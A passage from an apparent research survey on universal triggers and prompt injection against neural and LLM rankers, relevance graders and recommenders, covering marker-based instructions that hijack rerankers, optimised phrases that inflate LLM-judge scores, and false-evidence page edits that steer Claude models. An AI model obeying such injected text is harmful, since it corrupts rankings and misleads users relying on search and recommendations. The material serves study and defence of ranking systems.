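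Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order in a follow-up with newer models, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They inserted either the query or an instruction modelled on a public Kaggle contest into passages from the 2022 TREC track, then counted how often a model graded a passage higher than the human assessors had.

| Grader | Nothing inserted | Query inserted | Instruction inserted |
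|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 54% |

These figures are for English text. The paper's prose gives 19% and 23% for the passages with nothing inserted, so a difference of three or four points means little. The effect of the query on GPT-OSS-20B is barely larger than that, but the effect of the instruction is much larger. In other languages the instruction's success varied widely. On GPT-OSS-20B it ranged from 18% in Swahili, no better than inserting nothing, to 38% in Russian.

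The two studies probably got conflicting results because Alaofi and colleagues inserted a statement about the passage, while Vo and colleagues inserted a command to the grader. The models also differ, and the two newer ones are both open-weight models of moderate size. Neither study tested single words such as "relevant:" on an LLM grader, so it is unknown whether the strange successes on monoT5 would also occur there.

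That test will need controls of equal length, like those in the monoT5 experiment. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) rewrote passages while keeping their meaning. Summarising a passage consistently lowered the grade LLMs gave it, expanding a passage of low relevance raised it, and switching between the active and passive voice made almost no difference. Any inserted phrase lengthens a passage, so the added length alone could cause a small rise in its grade.

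## Injected phrases against LLM rankers

monoT5 can only answer "true" or "false", so words added to a passage can do no more than shift the balance between the two. An LLM reranker has learned to follow written instructions, and it receives the passages in the same prompt as the instructions for ranking them. A fixed phrase can therefore influence it in three ways.

| What the phrase does | Why it might work | What the attacker needs to know |
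|---|---|---|
| Repeats a label word | The model links certain words to a high score | The wording of the prompt, or a set of words to try |
| Asserts a verdict | The model believes what a document claims about itself | Roughly what the ranker looks for |
| Gives an instruction | The model obeys text that it finds inside a document | Sometimes the format of the answer |

All of these phrases can stay the same for any query, so each could in principle serve as a universal trigger. But they should work on different models, because a label word exploits a shortcut that any trained ranker might have learned, while an instruction works only on a model that follows it. Security researchers call an instruction hidden in a document a prompt injection.

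### Two instructions that point to a marker

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote two such instructions by hand. Both place an unusual marker in the attacker's passage and then refer to it. Decision Objective Hijacking replaces the task, telling the model to ignore the ranking instructions and report which passage contains the marker. Decision Criteria Hijacking redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant regardless of its content.

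The marker lets the phrase identify the attacker's passage without giving its position, which the attacker can't know in advance. The passage might appear as A or B, or as number 14 in a list of 20.

Task replacement has to specify an answer, such as a letter, so the attacker needs some knowledge of the ranker's output format. Redefinition keeps the original task and answer format, and Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

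Qian and colleagues tested both phrases on the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries. For pairwise ranking, they paired a passage of the highest grade with one of a lower grade. For setwise and listwise ranking, they used groups of four passages with different grades. They first ran the model on each pair or group without the phrase, then added the phrase to the end of a passage the model had not preferred and ran it again. An attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage or, in the listwise format, ranked it first.

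Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the published code. The table gives success rates on the 2019 queries in per cent, with the original figure before the slash and the replication after it.

| Model | Pairs, task replacement | Pairs, redefinition | Sets, task replacement | Sets, redefinition | Lists, task replacement | Lists, redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 100 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 73 | 69 / 71 | 16 / 30 | 29 / 18 |
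| Qwen3-8B | 91 / 96 | 27 / 8 | 72 / 87 | 62 / 84 | 20 / 22 | 29 / 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 / 96 | 95 / 95 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 96 | 52 / 55 | 98 / 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 / 99 | 71 / 71 | 98 / 95 | 91 / 91 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 59 / 40 | 100 / 100 |

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, followed the injected text at least 98% of the time in five of the six settings. Qwen3-8B followed it 20% to 91% of the time in the original study, depending on the format and the phrase.

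The highest rates are good evidence of universality. Each cell covers up to 4,096 cases from at most 43 queries, or about 95 cases per query. If the cases are spread evenly, a phrase that failed completely on one query could not succeed in more than 98% of cases, so a rate above 99.9% means the phrase worked for practically every query. The 71% rate for Gemma-3-27B doesn't show this, because all the failures could come from about a dozen queries.

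### What the replication confirmed and corrected

Most of the results reproduced well. The two studies differed by less than six percentage points on average in the pairwise and setwise formats. The largest differences were in the smaller Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, redefinition succeeded in 27% of pairs in the original study but 8% in the replication. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing environment caused these gaps.

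Yin and colleagues also found that an error in the original task-replacement phrase for lists made models produce invalid answers. They corrected the error after consulting Qian and colleagues, but the phrase remained much less effective in lists than in pairs on most models.

The success rates for listwise ranking may also mislead because they leave out invalid answers. In the replication, Llama-3.3-70B gave a valid order in only 2,919 of the 4,096 task-replacement cases. The injected passage came first in 1,595 cases, which is 55% of the valid answers but 39% of all cases. In the 1,177 invalid cases, the phrase broke the ranker's output without promoting the passage, and a real system would have to use some other order.

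**Larger models.** Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate, presumably because they follow instructions better. Yin and colleagues confirmed this general tendency but found clear exceptions. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed redefinition in 75% of pairs, while the next size up followed it in only 3%. Gemma-3-27B followed it in 71% of pairs, compared with 92% for Gemma-3-12B.

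A small test by Qian and colleagues on real web pages suggests the opposite. For each of ten search queries, they had an LLM rank Google's top ten pages, then added the redefinition phrase to the page in last place. Across eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, that page rose an average of 3.5 places out of a possible nine with Llama-3-8B, but only 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. Ten queries are too few to settle the question.

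**Document length.** Document length may also help explain the modest gains on web pages, since full pages are much longer than the TREC passages. Yin and colleagues found the highest success rates on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries that average 50 words, and lower rates on collections of longer texts. They suggest that a fixed phrase has less influence when it makes up a smaller share of the document. Length is not the only factor, since success rates were lower on one collection of medium-length texts than on another with longer ones.

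Qian and colleagues reported that the phrases work as well at the start of a passage as at the end. But in their own results for Qwen3-32B, redefinition succeeded in 95% of pairs at the end and 59% at the start, and the replication found nearly the same drop. Other models showed little difference in pairs. In groups of four, the end was often better by 10 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues found that the start worked best with BERT, so an attacker who doesn't know which type of ranker a search engine uses can't choose the best position with confidence.

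### Why a ruined ranking isn't one attacker's gain

Yin and colleagues also measured the effect on search quality. Each model reranked BM25's top 100 passages in groups of four, and every passage that assessors had graded 0 contained the injected phrase. When the task-replacement phrase was at the end of the passages, nDCG@10 for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to 0.07. Qian and colleagues had found a similar fall, from 0.74 to 0.07, with Llama-3-70B. Averaged over all the models and attack settings, nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 that BM25 achieves alone.

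Larger models' scores fell more, partly because they started higher. With task replacement at the end, all six Qwen3 models finished between 0.14 and 0.18, after starting between 0.55 and 0.75.

These figures describe the damage when dozens of passages carry the same phrase. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are equally relevant, the ranker places them first, and the other 80 all carry a phrase that always lifts a passage above those without it. The relevant passages drop to ranks 81 to 100, and nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0. But the average injected passage moves only from rank 60.5 to rank 40.5, because the other 79 carry the phrase too. If only one passage carried the phrase, it would move to first place, but nDCG@10 would fall only to 0.78.

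The collective test therefore overstates how much one attacker harms search quality and gives little indication of how far that attacker's page would rise. Yin and colleagues concede that the test's conditions are unlikely in practice, since the attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and edit all of them.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* tested the more realistic case of a single altered page, using a shopping assistant built on Amazon product data. A first search picked ten products, Qwen3-8B ranked them in the listwise format, and the same model then recommended three of the top five. The redefinition phrase was added to the product the reranker had ranked last. With the ten candidates held fixed, that product rose to an average rank of 3.8, and the assistant recommended it in about 44% of cases.

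The attack worked much less well when the first search ran again on the altered text. The product dropped out of the ten candidates about 40% of the time, apparently because the added text diluted its match with the query, and the assistant recommended it in only about 15% of cases. A list of ten is unusually short, and a product would be less likely to drop out of a list of 100. Text that an LLM wrote for each product, often repeating the user's query, led to a recommendation in about 54% of cases, but such text is not a universal trigger.

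### Short phrases against LLM scoring

The two injected instructions target rankers that compare documents, and neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested them on pointwise ranking. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* studies phrases that target models grading a single text. These phrases contain no instructions. Each consists of up to four ordinary English words, which a search chose because they raised the grade when added to the end of many different texts.

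The study used machine-written summaries of 100 articles and machine-written replies in 60 conversations. Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter version of T5 trained to follow instructions, did the grading during the search. Since the model outputs probabilities, its score can be the average of the possible grades, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, P(k)$$

The search tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated this for the next position. Almost any change in the text changes the average a little, so the search can detect small improvements. It used only 40 summaries and 24 replies, and the test set was a separate 80% of the articles and conversations.

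The study repeated the search with pairwise comparisons, measuring the probability that the altered text wins against an unaltered one, averaged over both orders of presentation.

| What the model judged | Score out of 5, before and after | Chance of winning a comparison, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 to 4.74 | 50.0% to 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 to 4.35 | 50.0% to 57.1% |
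| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 to 4.63 | 50.0% to 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 to 4.32 | 50.0% to 54.1% |

The two columns use different scales, but the effect on rank can be compared directly. With four added words, nearly every text ranked first among its competitors under scoring, while the altered text stayed near the middle under comparison.

The paper's explanation is that a phrase for scoring only has to make the model give a high grade, while a phrase for comparison has to work against every possible rival text. This is plausible but incomplete, because if the model compared two texts by internally grading each one, a phrase that raised the grade would also win comparisons. The weak comparison results suggest that the model does something different when it is given both texts together.

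Unlike the optimised words, Qian and colleagues' injected instructions did very well in pairwise comparisons. A command to choose the marked passage applies whatever the other passage contains, so it avoids the difficulty that the optimised words face. However, the optimised words were tested in pairwise comparisons only on Flan-T5-XL, which also mostly ignores injected commands. It is therefore unclear whether pairwise comparison protects rankers in general from short nonsense phrases, or whether Flan-T5-XL happens to compare texts robustly.

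The phrases for scoring also worked on models that the search had not used. The phrases for conversational continuity raised scores on nearly all the other models tested (Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5). The phrases for overall quality transferred less well, and the results for summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5, perhaps because the later words in longer ones were fitted to peculiarities of Flan-T5-XL. The phrases for attacking comparisons were too weak to be worth trying on other models.

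### Why T5 models ignore commands but respond to words

Flan-T5 was the clear exception in Yin and colleagues' tests. The versions with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters followed the injected instructions in only about 3% of cases on average, compared with 50% for Qwen3-0.6B. The Flan-T5 average excludes the listwise format, in which those models never gave a valid answer even without an attack. On the pairwise and setwise tests alone, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 70%, so the real gap is wider.

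Gemma-3-1B also had a low average, at 8%, but it could barely rank documents. Its nDCG@10 without any attack was 0.23, less than half that of BM25. The smaller Flan-T5 reached 0.66 and beat Qwen3-0.6B, so poor ranking doesn't explain its resistance.

T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Most current LLMs have only a decoder and read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes a model less likely to favour the last instruction in its input. They also suspect that T5's original training, which involved filling gaps in damaged text, may help it detect passages that don't belong. They did not test either idea. They found that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size (85% against 84%).

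monoT5 has the same encoder-decoder design, yet adding "relevant:" or "information:" moved passages by dozens of places. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the measurements. Parry and colleagues counted every place gained in a list of 1,000, while an injected instruction had to overturn the model's choice between passages of different grades. A small rise in probability, like the flea passage's, would lift a document past many weak competitors but not past one that the model scores as clearly relevant.

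The rest of the explanation is probably that a command works only if the model obeys it, while other phrases only need to shift the score. monoT5 learned a single task and scores text on whatever features its training rewarded, so it is unlikely to obey a command in a passage. Flan-T5 did learn to follow instructions, which makes its resistance to commands more surprising, but some features of a text still raise its scores. The four-word phrases pushed the three-billion-parameter version close to the maximum grade. An encoder-decoder design therefore seems to protect against injected commands but not against triggers in general.

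A direct test would run the same label words, optimised phrases and instructions on monoT5 and Flan-T5 with the same measure. It should also include a neutral phrase of the same length, which Qian and colleagues did not report. Any added text can change a close decision, so some of Flan-T5's 3% may not be due to the instruction. The test also needs larger encoder-decoder models, since the largest one tested has three billion parameters and the most vulnerable decoder-only models have far more.

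### Results from 2026

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which read a fixed set of web pages and recommended hotels, restaurants or tours. An attacking LLM edited one page for up to 20 rounds to move a chosen business to first place. Edits that made assertions worked better than edits that gave instructions. In 160 control runs without edits, the business never came first.

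In the visible body of the page, claims about the business's ranking put it first in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions did so in 2 of 12. The gap was widest for Sonnet 5, which sometimes identified an instruction as an injection and named the page it came from. Claims also worked better than instructions when hidden in link titles and image descriptions.

In the most detailed example, general praise earned the business only an honourable mention. It rose to second place when the claim imitated the evidence given for its rivals, with an invented position on a review site and a specific number of reviews. Spreading the same claim across many links then removed the business from the list, and going back to fewer copies put it first. With monoT5, by contrast, repeating a phrase five times had usually helped.

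These results seem to conflict with the earlier tests on LLM graders, in which claims mostly failed and commands often worked, but the two studies used different kinds of claims. Alaofi and colleagues attached a general verdict to passages that didn't deserve it, while Caville and colleagues supplied specific, false evidence for a real business that could plausibly have been a good answer. Such evidence has to fit the business and the question, so it is a poor candidate for a universal trigger. The Caville study also covers only eight combinations of query and model, and it tested recommendations rather than the reranking of a candidate list.

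*Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses still newer models, Gemma-4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as listwise rerankers with a sliding window. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it puts the ranking instructions and the passages in a single user message, so nothing in the message format marks the passages as less trustworthy than the instructions. But the setup disables all tools, so an injected command could affect the ranking but could not make the model open files or run programs. Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues tested none of these models, so the success rates near 100% apply to an earlier generation.

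## Why query-independent triggers exist

Developers train LLMs to follow instructions, so unsurprisingly some LLM rerankers follow an instruction hidden in a passage. It is harder to explain why "earthquakes" raises a page's score in a BERT ranker regardless of the query, or why "information:" does so in monoT5. The usual explanation is that the ranker has learned shortcuts.

A ranker can learn a shortcut when a feature that doesn't help a document answer the query often accompanies relevance in the training data. Anand and colleagues warn in their survey that models with very many parameters may learn patterns that are "right for the wrong reasons". Such a model ranks ordinary text well, and the flaw appears only when someone adds the feature to an irrelevant document. Some shortcuts depend on the query, such as a preference for passages that repeat its words, but a universal trigger needs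 one that works regardless of the query.

The standard argument for the existence of such triggers has four steps:

1. Training rewards any feature that separates relevant documents from non-relevant ones.
2. Some of these features depend only on the document.
3. The ranker learns them.
4. A few fixed words are enough to set them off.

The evidence for these claims is uneven, and much of it comes from models other than cross-encoders.

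### When a document-only feature lowers the loss

Suppose a ranker's score is the match between query and document plus a weight $w$ for some feature that a document either has ($x = 1$) or lacks ($x = 0$). Let $m$ be the relevant document's lead over the non-relevant one. The slope of the RankNet loss with respect to the weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\frac{x^+ - x^-}{1 + e^{m}}$$

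Training moves the weight against the slope of the loss, so the weight grows if relevant documents have the feature more often than the documents paired with them. If 60% of relevant documents and 40% of the others are neatly formatted, the average difference is 0.2, and the ranker learns to favour neat formatting for every query.

The denominator limits this effect. It is 2 when the two scores are equal and about 56 when the relevant document leads by 4, so a pair with that lead changes the weight only about 1/28 as much. One could object that a ranker that matches queries and documents well therefore has little reason to learn shortcuts.

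However, a ranker can't always separate the passages in a training pair by how well they match the query, because the labels are incomplete. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) points out that MS MARCO's labels leave out some answers and may not even mark the best one, so the "non-relevant" passage in a pair may answer the query just as well. In that case, learning any regular difference between the passages that annotators marked and those they passed over will reduce the loss.

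A second objection is that pairwise training should teach a ranker about style and format more readily than about topics. Both documents in a pair belong to the same query, and if BM25 supplied the non-relevant one, they usually share a subject. A query about volcanoes pairs one volcano passage with another, so the ranker can't use the subject to tell them apart. It would therefore be odd for a ranker to learn "earthquakes" and "childbirth" this way.

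### Do the labels favour certain documents?

In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) looked for query-independent signals in bi-encoders. They trained a simple classifier on document vectors from the BGE retriever to separate relevant documents from non-relevant ones without seeing any query. On unseen documents, the classifier did clearly better than chance on several collections, including Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, but it was close to chance on two scientific and medical collections.

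To find out what the classifier had picked up, the researchers had an LLM compare 500 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring documents and describe the difference. A second LLM then used the description to sort 250 new documents. For MS MARCO, the first LLM described high-scoring documents as clean, objective educational content and low-scoring ones as badly formatted, disjointed or commercial. Using this description, the second LLM sorted 69% of the new documents correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

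The labels have the same bias. In the four collections where the classifier did best, the documents marked as relevant tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream subjects. This often results from how people built the collection. In MIRACL, for instance, annotators wrote queries from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so opening paragraphs became the relevant ones. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) raises a similar concern that MS MARCO's full-page labels, which came from passages, may favour pages whose relevant information is in a single passage.

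Some of this is justified, since a commercial page with broken formatting is unlikely to answer most questions, as Valentini and colleagues concede. Search engines also use such signals deliberately. *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning* (2024) estimates a passage's relevance across all the queries users are likely to submit, so that a search engine can drop poor passages from its index.

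Research on language inference offers a direct way to measure how much a model can predict from such signals alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained the same small classifier twice on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from which the trigger "nobody" came. The classifier reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with only the second, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The equivalent test for a cross-encoder is to train it with the query blanked out and measure how well it still ranks the candidates.

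### Do rankers learn the bias?

Valentini and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data of two small bi-encoders. They took 1,000 queries, each with a relevant document, and about 200,000 unjudged documents similar in topic and length. They put the string "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the unjudged ones, then fine-tuned the models. In the test, only half of the relevant documents carried the string, so it no longer indicated relevance.

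The bi-encoders were worse at retrieving relevant documents that lacked "[X]". The gap also appeared when every relevant training document had the string, but it vanished when the string was evenly distributed. BM25 showed no gap in any condition. The experiment shows that a meaningless string can affect retrieval for unrelated queries purely through the training data, as the data-bias account of triggers requires.

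Their evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. They took Wikipedia paragraphs from the top and bottom tenth of the classifier's scores, matched the two groups on features such as length, and had an LLM write queries for both. Three widely used retrievers found the high-scoring paragraphs much more easily, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. This is an association, and they don't claim the learned preference causes the gap.

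These results may not extend to rerankers. A bi-encoder has to compute a document's vector before it receives any query, so the vector can readily encode a general assessment of the document. A cross-encoder processes the query and document together and could weigh each property of the document according to the query. Valentini and colleagues leave open whether cross-encoders learn similar preferences.

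Studies of how cross-encoders work internally suggest that they score relevance mostly by matching the query against the document. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, traced how information moves through a small cross-encoder (MiniLM) and two sizes of BERT reranker. The query and document tokens exchange information through most of the layers. Evidence of relevance collects in the query tokens and reaches the special token that produces the score only in the last few layers. Some of the most important components match identical words in the early and middle layers and words of similar meaning later. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) also found that a cross-encoder computes something like BM25, but matches meanings instead of exact words.

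A ranker that only matched documents to queries would give "tornadoes" no credit for a query about keyboards. A universal trigger must therefore either raise the score some other way or disrupt the matching. Analysis by Vast and colleagues suggests that MiniLM detects signs of non-relevance, whereas the larger models rely on signs of relevance. An added phrase could then raise MiniLM's score by masking a sign of non-relevance, even if the phrase doesn't look relevant to any query. They did not test triggers, so this is only a possibility.

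### From a learned feature to a trigger word

Even a ranker with a strong preference for encyclopedic prose might not react to a single encyclopedic word. Wallace and colleagues tested this last step on their own triggers with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

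Suppose a third of all sentence pairs are contradictions, but two thirds of the pairs containing a certain word are contradictions. The word's PMI with "contradiction" is then log 2, or about 0.69.

On SNLI, the trigger words had high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the label they caused, and "nobody" ranked first. High-PMI words such as "no", "tv" or "naked" also worked as triggers. Placing them before the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1% and 4%. An attacker could have found these triggers by counting words in the dataset, without a gradient search.

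The same test mostly failed on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset where the model picks the answer to a question from a paragraph. Some trigger words had high PMI, but others never appeared near the right kind of answer. Wallace and colleagues also built twenty triggers from high-PMI words, and the best was only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone. So bias in the data can fully account for the trigger words in one task but only partly in another.

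### Rankers tolerate irrelevant text

A trigger also has to avoid lowering the score by making the document longer and less focused. In *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020) measured how irrelevant text affects rankers' scores. They added a sentence from a passage graded 0 for relevance to the end of each judged passage for the 2019 TREC queries, which gave 9,260 comparisons. Each comparison counted as +1 if the ranker scored the longer version clearly higher, −1 if it scored the original clearly higher, and 0 if the difference was small. A difference was clear if it exceeded the typical gap between neighbouring results in a top ten.

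| Ranker | All passages | Passages graded 0 or 1 | Passages graded 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | −0.03 | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| BERT cross-encoder | +0.24 | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| monoT5 | +0.43 | +0.51 | +0.27 |

Both neural rerankers preferred passages with the extra sentence, even when the original already answered the query. Length alone doesn't explain this preference. When MacAvaney and colleagues compared equally relevant passages of different lengths, the score was −0.01 for BERT and +0.06 for monoT5. The rerankers also weren't simply rewarding useful additions. When the researchers added words from queries that each passage might answer, the score was −0.22 for BERT and −0.47 for monoT5.

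Parry and colleagues got a different result for unrelated text in their study of injected advertising. For each 2019 query, they inserted text at several places in the top 100 BM25 passages. To see how position interacts with content, they also inserted it directly before or after the passage's key sentence, the one whose vector was closest to the query's. The table gives the average number of places a passage dropped when the inserted text came from passages judged for other queries. Contriever and ColBERT are bi-encoders.

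| Model | Start | Middle | End | Before key sentence | After key sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Contriever | 13.6 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| monoT5 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| ColBERT | 5.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

All three neural models penalised unrelated text much less at the end of a passage than at the start, and less after the key sentence than before it. With the text at the end, monoT5 had a preference score of 0.30. If ties were rare, this means that about 35% of passages scored higher with the unrelated text than without it, compared with about 17% when the text was at the start.

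The conflict with MacAvaney and colleagues probably comes from the source of the text. Assessors mostly grade passages that search systems have returned for the query, so a passage graded 0 may still be about a related subject. When Parry and colleagues appended text from passages graded 0 or 1 for the same query, monoT5 ranked the passage 8.5 places higher. Text from relevant passages raised it by 15.9 places. Much of the apparent benefit of irrelevant text in the earlier study could therefore come from text that was loosely related to the query.

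Parry and colleagues explain the effect of position with a hypothesis they call attention bleed-through. Attention is the mechanism by which each token takes in information from the others. If a passage opens with a sentence that answers the query, the positive signal could spread to the text that follows and hide its irrelevance. In their notation, if $t_1$ is more relevant to query $q$ than $t_0$, then

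$$S(q,\ t_1 \oplus t_0) > S(q,\ t_0 \oplus t_1)$$

where $S$ is the score and $\oplus$ joins two texts. The same two texts thus get a higher score if the relevant one comes first.

The results fit this inequality but don't establish the mechanism. A ranker that gives more weight to early text, as Wang and colleagues suspected of BERT, would produce the same pattern. Text placed before the key sentence pushes that sentence further from the start, so comparing text placed before and after it can't distinguish the two explanations. Another comparison slightly favours the early-text explanation. If the positive signal weakened with distance, unrelated text should do the least harm right after the key sentence, but all three neural models penalised it slightly less at the end of the passage. Parry and colleagues found that the harm varied less near the key sentence, though.

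They also tested real advertising by inserting five promotional sentences that Wikipedia editors had rejected. They then had LLMs write sentences that promoted the same things using words from the target passage. At the end of the passage, the rejected sentences lowered its monoT5 ranking by 4.6 places, and those written by GPT-3.5 lowered it by 1.8. At the start, the drops were 12.9 and 8.7 places.

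None of this is a universal trigger, since Parry and colleagues say they can't yet use such text to improve a document's rank without knowing the query. The bias does make triggers less harmful to a document's score, because the surrounding text can offset most of the damage from several odd words. But it doesn't explain why particular words raise the score, or why Wang and colleagues' tokens worked best at the start, where unrelated text does the most harm.

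### Four explanations

Researchers have offered or implied four explanations for the words themselves, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Words that should work | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the ranking data | Words more common in documents marked relevant | Different or balanced training data |
| Topic bias from pre-training | Words on the same subjects, whatever the ranking data | A different pre-trained model |
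| A very large vocabulary | Odd words with no link to the labels | Retraining, even with only a new random seed |
| Confusion with prompt or label words | Words from the template, more than other words of equal length | A different template |

A large vocabulary could produce triggers even in a ranker that has learned no shortcut from its data. Wang and colleagues remark that in a neural network with so many dimensions, it is unsurprising that some tokens from a large vocabulary always lead to a particular prediction. Suppose each of BERT's 30,000 tokens shifts the average score by a random amount, normally distributed around zero. The best token will lie about four standard deviations above the mean. If the effects of five positions simply add up, the best five-token phrase raises the score by about 20 standard deviations, while a random phrase typically moves it by about two, so a search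 would find a strong trigger.

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes a variant in which the trigger's words carry meaning. It conjectures that a trigger for a text generator acts like a vector near the kind of text the attacker wants. For a ranker, a trigger's vector might be close to those of typical relevant passages, even if its words rarely occur in them.

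### How the explanations fare

The recurring trigger words that Wang and colleagues found were rare and did not have high mutual information with the relevance label. This does not fit the simplest data-bias explanation, under which trigger words should resemble "nobody" in SNLI, a word strongly associated with the contradiction label.

The finding is weaker than it looks, though, because ordinary mutual information depends on how often a word occurs. Suppose half of the training documents are relevant, and a word appears in one document in a thousand, always a relevant one. Its mutual information with the label is only about 0.001 bits out of a possible 1, although its PMI is at its maximum. If Wang and colleagues used the ordinary measure, a rare word could not have scored high. Repeating the check with PMI would settle this. The ranker could also have learned a preference from common words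 and extended it to rare ones with similar embeddings.

A pre-training bias would explain why topics recurred across Wang and colleagues' two collections, but the collections may also share some topics, and the study had no second pre-trained model for comparison. Large vocabularies could also produce themes. The HotFlip estimate depends on a token's embedding, so if "tornadoes" scores well, "hurricane" probably will too. The words that lowered scores showed no clear topics, which fits the vocabulary explanation better than a general topic bias.

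Valentini and colleagues compared the query-independent preferences of three bi-encoders with different base models and overlapping training data. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.69, which suggests that shared data matters. But they also compared BGE with its pre-trained version and found that fine-tuning strengthened the signal on most collections, so some of the signal was probably present before training on ranking data. Their descriptions of favoured documents concern style far more than subject. The exception is a collection of scientific abstracts, where health topics scored high, but that description classified only 59% of new documents correctly.

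In the monoT5 tests by Parry and colleagues, the control phrase "information:" worked far better than "relevant:" on the small model, so the confusion explanation can't depend on the word "relevant". A looser version is still possible, in which monoT5 reacts to the field-label format. Parry and colleagues tend to favor this version because the control words had little effect on models other than T5. But phrases containing "relevant" also promoted passages with ELECTRA, whose input contains no such prompt word. For that model, the effect must come from its ranking data, its pre-training or chance.

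The gain from the trigger "information:" roughly halved from the small monoT5 to the base model and became a small loss on the large one. All sizes share the same template, label words and ranking task, so neither a fixed bias in the data nor confusion with the prompt predicts these changes on its own. A larger model might learn different shortcuts from the same data, but the vocabulary explanation fits the erratic pattern most easily.

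MacAvaney and colleagues found similar differences with other features. Removing common words and punctuation raised passages with a BERT cross-encoder (+0.18) but lowered them sharply with EPIC (−0.94), which uses the same pre-trained BERT and MS MARCO training data but encodes queries and documents separately. Models with the same pre-training and training data can therefore prefer different text. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that a preference for formal text could come either from annotators, who may choose formal answers, or from BERT's pre-training on books and Wikipedia.

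The explanations most plausibly work together. Training gives rankers some query-independent preferences, and a search through a huge vocabulary finds words that happen to exploit them, along with words that work for no systematic reason. The evidence for these preferences is good, at least in bi-encoders, but nobody has yet traced a particular promoting word in a cross-encoder to a particular bias in the model's training data.

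### Experiments that would separate them

The clearest way to test why these triggers exist would be to train twelve cross-encoders, one for each combination of two ranking datasets, two pre-trained models and three random seeds. Researchers would use half of the queries to find a universal trigger for each ranker, then test every trigger on all twelve rankers with the other half. If triggers transfer mainly between rankers trained on the same ranking data, data bias is the likely cause. If they transfer mainly between rankers with the same starting model, pre-training is the likely cause. If they fail even on a ranker that differs only in its seed, most of the effect comes from randomness in training.

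A second version of one dataset could remove document-only signals. For two queries on similar subjects, each relevant passage would also serve as the non-relevant example for the other query. Suppose the match gives the right passage a lead of $m$ for both queries, and one passage receives a bonus $\Delta$ that ignores the query. The combined loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m+\Delta)}\right) + \log\left(1+e^{-(m-\Delta)}\right)$$

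With $m = 1$, the loss is 0.63 without a bonus and 0.82 with a bonus of 1, so training would discourage the bonus. The queries must be about similar subjects, because a passage about a different subject is so easy to reject that training on the pair would barely change the ranker. However, the ranker would also lose legitimate signals of quality and might rank worse.

Planting "[X]" in a cross-encoder's training data, as Valentini and colleagues did with bi-encoders, would test whether a trigger search can find a known shortcut. If the search returns "[X]" for a strong bias but unrelated odd words for a weak one, finding odd words in an ordinary ranker is little evidence either way about whether it has shortcuts.

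To test whether monoT5 confuses trigger phrases with its prompt, researchers could retrain it with a new template and see whether the strongest phrases change to match. Nogueira and colleagues tried other label words, which suggests that the experiment is feasible.

Researchers could use interpretability tools to trace how a successful trigger changes a model's score. *MechIR* (2025) provides software for activation patching, which copies internal values from a run with the altered text into a run with the original to see which parts of the model change the score. In its demonstration, several components of a cross-encoder responded consistently to added query words. A universal trigger that works through the same components is probably imitating a query match, while one that bypasses them more likely relies on a signal that depends only on the document.

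## Triggers for a group of related queries

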